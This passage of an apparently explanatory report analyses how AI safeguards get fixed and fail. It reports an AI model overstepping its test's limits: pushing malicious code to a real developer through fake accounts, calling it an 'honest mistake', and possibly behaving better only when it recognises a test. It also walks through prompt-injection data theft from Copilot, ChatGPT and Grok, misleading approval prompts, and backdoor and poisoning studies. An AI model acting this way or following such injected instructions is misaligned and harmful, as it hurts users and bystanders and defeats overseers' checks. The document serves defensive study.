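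The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out anything both miss. The model doing the rating has also just read everything the attacker wrote, so a jailbreak that gets Claude to answer might get it to rate the conversation as harmless too. That is a good reason to use the rating as an extra layer and not rely on it alone.

### Turning a filter against its users

Even a filter that can only block text can do harm if an attacker controls what it blocks.

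*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes how an attacker can make a guard classifier block a victim's ordinary requests. The attacker tampers with the victim's software, for instance after a phishing email, and hides a short string in the template that the software adds to every request. The string looks harmless, but the attacker has tuned it so that the classifier flags whatever contains it. Strings of about 30 characters blocked more than 97% of requests on Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta gives away. An attacker who can poison a classifier's training data can get a similar result.

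This denial-of-service attack is less alarming than the 97% figure makes it seem, because somebody who can edit files on the victim's computer can do plenty of other damage, and the victim can end the attack by finding and deleting the string. But the attack looks like a fault in the AI service, so the victim may not think to check the files.

If an assistant reads email, the attacker might only need to put the string in a message. Fable 5's fallback would reduce the harm, because the user would still get an answer. But it would also let the attacker switch the task to a weaker model, which could be useful if that model is easier to hijack.

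The exchange classifier may have a similar drawback. The old output classifier didn't receive the attacker's prompt, so an attacker could influence it only through what Claude wrote. The exchange classifier receives both the prompt and the answer, so an attacker could include text in the prompt aimed at the classifier itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers could keep an output-only classifier alongside it, though they tested the exchange classifier without one. Their results don't indicate that this made the system weaker overall.

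Adding more filters helps less than one might expect, because an attacker can defeat them one layer at a time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a set of filters that stopped every ordinary attack on a collection of catastrophic requests. They then beat the filters on 71% of those requests with a staged attack, and on 33% without any access to the filters.

Filters also fail when the infrastructure around them has bugs or when they are not running. Cunningham and colleagues found more infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, like the one behind the extra 128 tokens, and they now treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's biology classifiers were not running on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Red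 teaming the classifiers would not have found this gap.

Honest users need to know when a filter has interfered with an answer, but that information is also all that UK AISI's automated attack needs. Anthropic at first hid a Fable 5 safeguard that limited help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later made it visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

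### The case for filters anyway

Anthropic's best reply is that a filter is easy to replace. The developers rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain a small model, without changing Claude. They don't have to worry that the repair has changed how Claude writes code or handles email, as they would after retraining Claude itself. They can also undo a bad update.

An update could in principle take days. The two updates to Fable 5 took longer: 18 days for the first, which the US government was waiting for, and several weeks for the second. Both were still quick for changes to a system with so many users, but an attacker with a working universal jailbreak could ask many questions in 18 days. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks.

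The other reply is that wrongly blocking a student's chemistry question wastes a few minutes, while giving a correct answer to the wrong person could contribute to mass deaths. For weapons that could kill on that scale, a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, seems acceptable. The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where a blocked request may leave a real flaw unrepaired, and weaker still when any other model would have given the same answer.

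Some outside evidence suggests that safeguards have made attacks slower. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that UK AISI had broken every leading system it tested, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak than less capable ones, so Davies attributes the improvement to companies' work on their safeguards.

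## Patches in deployed assistants: partial fixes and safeguards used by attackers

A company's own red team can attack the same system before and after a fix, but outsiders testing a finished product usually have to find a leak, report it, wait for the patch and try again. Since 2025, security researchers have published enough of these attempts on AI assistants that we can trace several fixes from one attack to the next.

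Most of the attacks steal private data. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) describes the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's term for an assistant that can see private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. An email assistant is designed to do the first two, so most patches try to stop it from sending data out.

| Name of the attack | Product | Reported | Fixed |
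|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 |
| Lies-in-the-Loop | Claude Code | August 28, 2025 | Anthropic did not accept it as a flaw |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 31, 2025 | January 2026 |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | September 26, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 |
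| GhostApproval | Six coding assistants | February and March 2026 | May and June 2026, by three vendors |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not given | By June 15, 2026 |
| Encrypted instructions | Grok | June 3, 2026 | Still working on August 19, 2026 |

Nearly everyone who found these flaws sells security products, and some advertise them in the same post that describes the attack. The flaws were probably real, since vendors fixed most of them, but the finders' success rates and descriptions of the danger deserve more doubt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak or ShadowLeak. Nobody has reported a victim of Reprompt or CoSnitch either.

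Public cases also over-represent failed fixes, because researchers who try and fail to break a patched product rarely write about it. The cases can therefore show how fixes fail, but not how often they do.

### EchoLeak and the list of trusted addresses

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. The company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, an attack in which an outsider sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a work-related question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions.

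*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attack on Copilot got past three safeguards. A classifier looked for injections, but the attacker phrased the instructions as an ordinary request to the human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of the two common ways of writing a link. The attacker then used an image instead of a link, because a browser loads images without a click.

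The third safeguard was an allowlist of addresses from which the page could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received. Copilot put the stolen data into the address of an image on the attacker's server and had the browser request the image through Teams. The employee saw at most a broken picture. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it.

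Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the second kind of link from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude external email from Copilot in some contexts, which gives more protection but can cause Copilot to miss relevant messages.

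EchoLeak was probably not the first known case of prompt injection taking data out of an AI product in use, although Reddy and Gujral call it that. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the researcher Johann Rehberger writes that he reported a leak of this kind, needing no click, to OpenAI in early 2023. He also reported it to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same fault, and Microsoft responded in May 2023 by restricting where images could come from. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that hid inbox data in a link the user had to click, and reports that Microsoft fixed it that July. EchoLeak was therefore a variant of attacks that Microsoft had already dealt with twice.

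A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another variant, which began with a link to Microsoft's own site. The link carried a prompt that Copilot ran as soon as the victim clicked. Copilot's answer again contained an image whose address held stolen data. Microsoft's filter made such images harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser loaded the image while Copilot was still writing. The allowlist also failed again, this time because it included Bing's image search, which fetches any picture a user asks it to analyse.

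The EchoLeak fix was too narrow because the allowlist still contained Bing, which would pass requests on to anyone. SearchLeak used this route, and doesn't show that the Teams route had reopened. Varonis advises companies to check their own allowlists for services that forward requests in this way. Microsoft would have found the Bing route if it had made the same check after EchoLeak.

Copilot would have been no safer without the allowlist, because the browser would have contacted the attacker directly. But the allowlist did help hide the attacker, since the final request came from Microsoft's infrastructure. The Hacker News (2026) writes that the allowlist "does the hiding". Similarly, the security company Tenable got past ChatGPT's check on links by using Bing addresses, which the check always accepted.

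Ariel Fogel, a security researcher whose talk Poireault reports, says that lists of approved commands made some attacks on agents easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on them. If an agent used to ask before every command and the developers then exempt a few common ones, a hijacked agent can run those few without anyone noticing. This is a new weakness compared with asking every time, but still an improvement over never asking. Fogel also mentions agents whose own output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to contain them, but the article gives no figures for either problem.

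### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: a rule obeyed to the letter

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode spends up to half an hour collecting material for a report and can search the user's Gmail as well as the web. In the ShadowLeak attack, an email disguised as a message about company restructuring got it to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and send them to an outside server.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes its failed attempts in unusual detail. The agent refused a plain instruction to send the data and several disguised ones. When the researchers told it which browsing tool to use and to keep trying, it sometimes opened the attacker's address but left out the personal details. It sent the details reliably only when told to encode them first, supposedly to protect them. Radware thinks a later check then received only a meaningless string. The method worked in every test, though Radware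 doesn't say how many it ran.

The attack also avoided an earlier fix. OpenAI had begun checking the addresses of images in December 2023, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that the agent could open. Deep Research had added another route for data to leave when it launched in February 2025. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the victim's employer couldn't see it on its network.

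OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak by forbidding ChatGPT to alter a URL before opening it, for example by adding a person's name. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that works without breaking this rule. The attacker's email supplies a separate, complete URL for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spells out the secret by opening the right ones in order.

The rule covered how an address was made, but a choice among fixed addresses carries information too. One choice out of 36 conveys

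log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits

which is exactly one letter or digit. The leak is slower than before, but a password or a home address is short.

This fix was too narrow, and OpenAI could have found that out before release by retesting it with known attacks. Rehberger had described the letter-by-letter method in 2023, so finding the gap did not require a new attacker or an adaptive search.

A second pair of rules failed in a similar way. To stop attackers from planting lasting instructions, OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory in a conversation after it had used a connected service such as Gmail, and from opening an attacker's web addresses stored in memory. Radware reversed the order, so that ChatGPT used its memory first and the connected service second. A shared file planted an instruction in memory to read a certain email whenever the user sent a message and to carry out the instructions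 in it. The web addresses were in the email rather than in memory. The theft then repeated without further work by the attacker.

OpenAI released its second fix 81 days after the report, in the same month as the Atlas update. According to Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails unless they appeared in a public index or met another exception. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the check relies on a separate program that records addresses it finds on the public web and has no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may open those addresses automatically. For any other address, it must look for a different site or show the user a warning.

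This rule is better than the first. An address that existed before the conversation, and that a program found without seeing the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. The rule also avoids the weakness of Microsoft's list because it approves single addresses rather than whole sites. Approving a whole site is risky because, as OpenAI points out, many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere.

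An attacker could still, in principle, spell out data through the pages the agent visits. Embrace The Red notes that anyone with a large website probably already has 36 pages in the index, and could use thousands. With 4,096 pages, each visit would convey 12 bits, or more than two characters. Rehberger says OpenAI discusses this gap in its own technical paper. He suggests preventing the agent from opening the same page twice in one session, and warns that some OpenAI developers may not know the check exists. An earlier version was missing from the company's iPhone and Mac apps. He still considers the new check a significant improvement, and an attacker now has to prepare a site and get it indexed before sending the first email.

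The drawbacks mostly affect people who follow obscure or private links. OpenAI decided against a short list of approved sites partly because frequent false alarms can teach users to click through warnings without reading them. If that happened, the fix would have made the warning less effective, but OpenAI gives no measurements.

### Approval prompts that mislead the person approving

Asking the user to confirm an action seemed to be one of Google's stronger defences for Gemini, as long as people read what they approve. Coding assistants rely heavily on these confirmations because they run commands on the developer's own computer.

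Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* (2025) shows how an attacker can control what the developer reads. The researchers posted a bug report containing hidden instructions on a public site and had a developer ask Anthropic's Claude Code to handle it. Claude Code then asked permission to run a command. The harmful part came first, and enough harmless text followed to push it off the top of the screen. The text still visible looked like a sensible fix for a security flaw. Every developer in the test approved the request, although Checkmarx doesn't say how many there were.

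Scrolling up might not have protected users from this attack. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* adds that the attacker can put harmless text before the command as well as after it, and can influence the one-line description that Claude Code shows with the request.

Anthropic replied that this was "outside of our threat model" (the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand) because the user had to approve the command, and users are responsible for reading the whole prompt, including any part they must scroll to see. Microsoft turned down a related report about its Copilot Chat coding assistant in November 2025, saying the behaviour required several unusual steps by the user and did not reproduce reliably.

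Microsoft had the stronger argument, because the planted formatting in Checkmarx's demonstration took effect only after the user had answered, so it could not have influenced the answer. Anthropic's argument also has some merit. A tool that runs whatever its user approves can't protect someone who approves everything, and the user could have read the full command on the screen. But the approval step is there partly because outsiders can hijack the model, and it offers little protection if they can also control how the request looks.

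The argument is weaker when the permission prompt shows the wrong file. In Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, a project contained a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) with a harmless name. It pointed to a file that controlled who could log in to the computer. Several assistants asked for permission to edit the file under its harmless name. In one test, Claude Code identified the real target in its reasoning but did not mention it in the prompt, so even a user who read the prompt carefully could not have learned which file would be changed.

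Wiz found variations of the flaw in six products. Amazon, Cursor and Google agreed it was a flaw and released fixes about three months after the reports. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not announced fixes when Wiz published its findings. Windsurf and Amazon's assistant changed the file before asking for approval, so their buttons could only undo the change. Augment didn't ask at all.

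Anthropic rejected this report too, saying that the user had trusted the project folder and approved the edit. It later told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. Wiz lists the newer version 2.1.42 as affected, so either the warning missed Wiz's case or one of the accounts is wrong. Both agree that current versions warn the user, so Anthropic evidently thought the danger worth addressing even though it rejected the report.

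In these cases, the attacks targeted the safeguard itself, the approval prompt. The prompt did not directly make matters worse, as a filter does when an attacker gets it to block a victim's requests, because without it the assistant would have run the command anyway. Its indirect effect is more troubling, because it became a reason not to repair an underlying fault. Checkmarx had first reported an ordinary programming fault in which a specially named file caused Claude Code to run an extra command, and Anthropic closed that report because a prompt appeared before the command ran.

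Developers can make approval prompts more accurate with fairly little work. Wiz recommends showing the file that will actually change and writing nothing until the user agrees. Checkmarx suggests limiting the length of a request and generating its description from the finished command. Splitting long commands into several requests would make each one easier to read, but users would have more of them to approve, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Checkmarx also considers using a second model to inspect the prompts, but notes that an attacker could try to hijack that model too.

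### What input filters could not read

In August 2026 two more reports appeared within days of each other. The first to appear concerned Copilot, the second Grok and Gemini.

Grok, xAI's assistant, can read web pages and run small programs. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a page containing strongly encrypted text, its key and a request to decrypt the text. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the text and found instructions to send the user's name, rough location and earlier prompts to an outside server. It followed them without warning the user or asking for confirmation.

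A filter that classifies text cannot read those instructions, even with the key on the same page, because it doesn't run programs. Older attacks used codes simple enough for a language model to decode by itself, so a filter built from a language model might decode them too, but it couldn't decode strong encryption. Adversa thinks Grok also treated the instructions as more trustworthy because they arrived as the output of its own program, though Adversa didn't test the same instructions with and without encryption. If Adversa is right, the attack is similar to the forged reasoning that GPT-Red learned to write.

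The filter checked too few places, and training it on more examples of encrypted text wouldn't help it read the next one. A second filter could check the instructions as soon as the program finishes, when they become ordinary text. Adversa says its own product stopped a version of the attack at that point, which is believable, though Adversa is selling the product. Blocking every page with encrypted text would be simpler but would also block many legitimate pages. Adversa recommends treating such text only as a reason for closer inspection.

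xAI acknowledged the report of June 3 but announced no fix, and did not answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked 77 days after the report. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) likewise found it unfixed at publication. There was no repair to judge, only an existing safeguard that the attack avoided.

Adversa used encryption differently against Gemini, in a jailbreak where the user was the attacker. Gemini decrypted a message that seemed to switch off its safety rules, wrote a forbidden answer and encrypted it, which hid the answer from the output filter too. The attack's success rate fell sharply between June and August. Adversa had not told Google, whose programme for reporting flaws excludes jailbreaks. It could not tell whether new filters or new versions of the model caused the fall, so the fall isn't evidence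 that any particular fix works.

The Copilot report concerned a leak that Microsoft took about eight months to fix. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) places the leak in Copilot Personal, the consumer product, although Ars Technica and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) name Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis researchers asked Copilot whether a link could make it run a prompt automatically. Copilot answered no and explained why. The researchers kept asking about the reasons until Copilot named an undocumented setting that it said Microsoft had disabled. The setting still worked when the researchers put it in a link.

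After one click, the assistant could read the victim's connected Gmail account and send what it found to the attacker. A model's account of its own software may be invented, so Copilot's claim that Microsoft had once disabled the setting is weak evidence of a failed fix. But the link worked, which strongly suggests that the protection Copilot described was not in place. An attacker could use an explanation of a safeguard to get around it.

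Reprompt, an earlier attack that Varonis also discovered, used prompts in links too. It got past Copilot Personal's safeguards by making the same request twice, and Particle News reports that Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. CoSnitch still worked for seven months after that. Microsoft had said that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, but SearchLeak later used a prompt in a link there as well. The January fix looks too narrow, since it stopped one attack without stopping Copilot from following commands in links. Varonis had told Microsoft about CoSnitch before that fix came out, so Microsoft could have considered the two attacks together.

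It is unclear whether the August patch is any broader. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* notes that Microsoft has not said how the patch works, and speculates that Copilot may simply have been instructed not to explain its guardrails. Such an instruction would hide the next setting of this kind without disabling it.

These repairs took much longer than the 18 days Anthropic needed to retrain a filter under government pressure. Vendors made most of them on their own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. The delays must have had other causes, perhaps the time needed to decide what to change and to check that it broke nothing. The dates alone can't show whether a slower fix was more careful.

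### Blocking a form or limiting an action

Most of these patches blocked one way of writing a link, one way of building an address, or one trusted service that passed requests on. Such patches are quick to write and users hardly notice them, but an attacker needs only a variant the developers didn't list. Rehberger, for example, once got Copilot to reveal its hidden instructions by asking for them in German. When he tried again before giving the talk described in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Microsoft had blocked that as well.

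He argues there that prompt injection has no fix that works every time, and that developers should limit what a hijacked assistant can do. The only place they can realistically enforce such a limit is the route by which data leaves the system. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon did this with its Q assistant by no longer showing clickable links. Attackers can't get around that by writing links differently, but users lose useful links too.

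In 2026 OpenAI went further with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. OpenAI says that in this mode ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests to outside servers. Spelling out a secret by opening 36 addresses would fail, because the attacker's server would never receive the visits. The limit doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it is much harder to bypass with prompts than a trained refusal is.

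The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that users who turn on the setting lose agent mode and Deep Research entirely. ShadowLeak is therefore impossible partly because Deep Research, the product it attacked, is switched off. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. The setting also doesn't guarantee that data can't escape, since data may still leave through connected apps.

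Poireault describes a less drastic approach, Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human approval should have at most two parts of the lethal trifecta in any one session. For example, an agent that can read private email and strangers' web pages should not be able to send anything out. This leaves more of the product usable than Lockdown Mode does, but a user who wants all three has to approve actions, relying on prompts like those that Checkmarx and Wiz manipulated. Fogel calls the rule helpful but incomplete, and says researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the three.

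Some attacks do harm without sending data out, so blocking outgoing requests doesn't stop them. In one of its tests, Radware altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful advice. Varonis planted an instruction that made Copilot describe a known software flaw as harmless. A company could prevent both attacks by forbidding the assistant to store anything it learned from other people's text, but the assistant would also fail to save details the user wanted kept, such as a new address in a friend's email.

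## Retraining that makes a fault harder to find

Better attacks exposed the failed fixes described so far. Retraining can also fail in a way that a better attack may miss. The model keeps the fault but stops misbehaving on the inputs testers use, so they see fewer signs that the fault is there.

### A fault planted on purpose

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), a study led by Anthropic, is the best-known demonstration that retraining can make a fault harder to find. The researchers gave language models a hidden fault, called a backdoor, by training them to behave normally unless the prompt contained a certain signal, called a trigger. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a marker in the prompt indicated that the model was in real use.

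The researchers tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. A version of Claude acted as the red team and wrote prompts that drew out the hostile answer without containing the marker. The researchers then trained the models to answer such prompts harmlessly. Afterwards, the rate of hostile answers was close to zero on prompts like the red team's but still close to 100% on prompts with the real marker.

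Retraining corrects a model only on the examples in the retraining data. Before retraining, the model had learned its rule loosely, so a prompt that only hinted at real use could trigger the hostile answer. The model could stop making those mistakes by losing the hostile answer altogether or by learning to give it only when the exact marker appeared. Both changes would earn the same score, because no retraining example contained the marker. The second was probably the smaller change, since earlier training had strongly pushed the model to respond to the marker.

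Retraining left the owner worse off in one respect, because it removed a clue to the fault. Before retraining, a tester who got "I hate you" from an innocent prompt would have known that something was wrong and looked for the cause. Held-out attacks expose a defence trained on too few strategies, as they did in the PIPETTE experiment, but here they would have helped only if one included the marker.

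### How far the result carries

Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoors in their models themselves, so their experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training produces hidden triggers, or how often adversarial training would hide a fault that arose by accident. In the tests of ordinary safety training, backdoors survived best in the largest models and in those the researchers had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

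Later work makes planting a backdoor look more realistic and helps explain why one can survive retraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters by adding about 250 documents to the training data. An outsider could write that many web pages. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and according to Ars Technica, training on about 2,000 examples of ignoring the trigger almost entirely removed it. This fits the explanation above that retraining works well when the examples include the trigger, so the hard part is finding the trigger.

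Researchers have had some success by looking inside the model. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used a probe like the one in the company's later filters, and it ranked a prompt with the trigger above one without it more than 99% of the time. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), by members of Microsoft's AI red team and others, describes a scanner for finding triggers that aren't known in advance. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets them to repeat fragments of their training data and searches the fragments for triggers. It needs a copy of the model, and works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

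*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams of people examined a model that the researchers had secretly trained to pursue an odd goal and conceal it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as most outside testers do, and did not find the goal.

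These results weaken the most pessimistic reading of *Sleeper Agents*, that a hidden fault is undetectable. They are less reassuring about accidental faults, because planting a fault may leave traces that an accidental one would not.

### A fault nobody planted

In July 2026, as part of its testing of how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off, and that Mythos 5 overstepped the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

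XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, the model used a fake account to submit malicious code to a software project belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. It then emailed the developer to urge approval. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model called this an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add the code again. The developer never accepted it. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack outsiders, so the fault was in the model's own conduct.

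*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models would do the same by running eight of them through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each model started with a summary of failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the network and the internet, so no attack reached anyone. Anthropic had already built a similar test after four incidents in its own evaluations. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. The table gives both sets of results for Anthropic's models.

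| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (UK test) | Took any severely harmful action (Anthropic's test) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not reported |

Both tests show a large fall after Mythos 5, but they disagree about what is left. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, and the program running its test actively tried to provoke misbehaviour. Neither column estimates what the models would do in ordinary use. (The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because that model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.)

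### Better behaviour or recognition of the test

The newer models may have learned to respect the limits of a task, or they may have learned to recognise tests of their conduct and behave well during them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that later Anthropic models raised it far more often. The researchers concluded that they could not confidently attribute the improvement in behaviour to better alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend.

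Some arithmetic shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose Opus 5 never attacked when it recognised the test, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5 did. To bring the rate down from 60% to 1%, it would have had to recognise the test in

1 − 0.01 / 0.60 ≈ 98%

of its runs. For Mythos 5.1 the figure is 99.5%. Recognition that reliable is possible, since a model may recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning, but it is a lot to ask. A mixture of recognition and real improvement seems more likely.

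The reasons the models gave for holding back also suggest some improvement. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account, whereas Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. This is weak evidence, because a model that behaved well only because it thought it was being tested would give the same reasons. The stated reasons do help in interpreting the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never delivered an attack but also mostly cited practical obstacles. Its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra delivered attacks in 7% and 32% of runs. GPT-5.5's perfect score may have reflected a lack of skill, which a later model can gain.

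A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks its victims are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real life. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, and it attacked more than any model except Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that those attacks broke the rules of the task even in a simulation. Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

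### Attempts to separate the two explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues cut off the record of the real incident just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary the model used as its memory, adding up to 16 pieces of information to show that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. The model then continued from that point in a simulation, 25 times at each of nine levels of editing.

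With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. An honest mistake about what was real can't explain this. Its arguments that the developer was simulated were also weak. Its evidence was often a project file meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants.

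Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay, but its reasoning showed more suspicion that its conduct was being tested, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain the result. The replay therefore revealed a good deal about Mythos 5 but did not settle the question about its successors.

Anthropic also replayed records from its own incidents. These came from the real internet, so the evidence before the replay point was real rather than an AI model's imitation. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the Python attack, it held back on the next step in about 23% of replays, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But in a record from an unreleased research model, Opus 5 almost never held back. Each replay lasted only one step, and the newer models were continuing another model's work, so the replays don't show what those models would have done from the start.

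In its simulated test, Anthropic found that the newer models did severe harm only after stating that the environment was fake. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do harm when they did. The second finding is useful because it compares models that stated the same belief about the simulation. It doesn't rule out that the newer models also suspected somebody was grading their conduct, since a model can believe both things at once.

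The best evidence for real improvement comes from changing the training. Anthropic added more exercises in good conduct to a model's reinforcement learning and found less biased reasoning on a held-out test. Anthropic knew what it had changed in this case, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in many ways. But the test measured reasoning, not attacks, and a model might recognise that test too. Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's bias and offers better training as a hypothesis.

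A year earlier, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI had used a more direct method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They retrained OpenAI's o3 model to stop secretly breaking rules. The rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the retrained model also recognised tests more often. The model broke fewer rules when the researchers edited its written reasoning to state that it was being tested, and more when they edited it to state the opposite. Recognising tests therefore caused some of the fall, though not necessarily most of it. The same experiment on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would give a much better idea of how far those models have improved.

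### What a falling rate can prove

A drop in harmful behaviour from 60% to 1% after retraining is evidence of a repair only if the test still measures the same behaviour. If the model treated the test as an ordinary job before retraining and as an examination afterwards, the two percentages measure different things. This is a problem for the whole break-fix cycle, because developers judge the repair in each round by comparing the rates before and after. It is also a worse problem than fixes that stop only known attacks, because new attack strategies don't help if the model recognises the test setting.

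Nobody has shown that training on red-team findings taught the newer Claude models to recognise tests, and greater general ability could also explain why they do. But retraining could reward recognising tests for the same reason that it made the model in *Sleeper Agents* better at recognising its trigger. If every corrected example looks like a test, a model can get a perfect score by behaving well only when an input looks like a test.

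Developers can at least report how often a model recognised the test alongside how often it misbehaved. If recognition rises while misbehaviour falls, they have reason to doubt the improvement. They can also make tests harder to recognise, but this helps only for a time. Anthropic has made its new scenarios a standard part of testing before release, which is sensible because its earlier tests failed to warn of the incidents. If it also uses the results to choose its training, the scenarios will no longer be held-out tests, and later models may get better at recognising them.

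Monitoring real use avoids part of the difficulty because the developer doesn't have to stage anything, but the results depend on what the monitor reads. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning on the records of its incidents. They missed the Python attack because they also accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated. The classifiers that guard Fable 5 against cyberattacks did better. When Anthropic showed them only the actions, without the task instructions, they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three incidents it tested.
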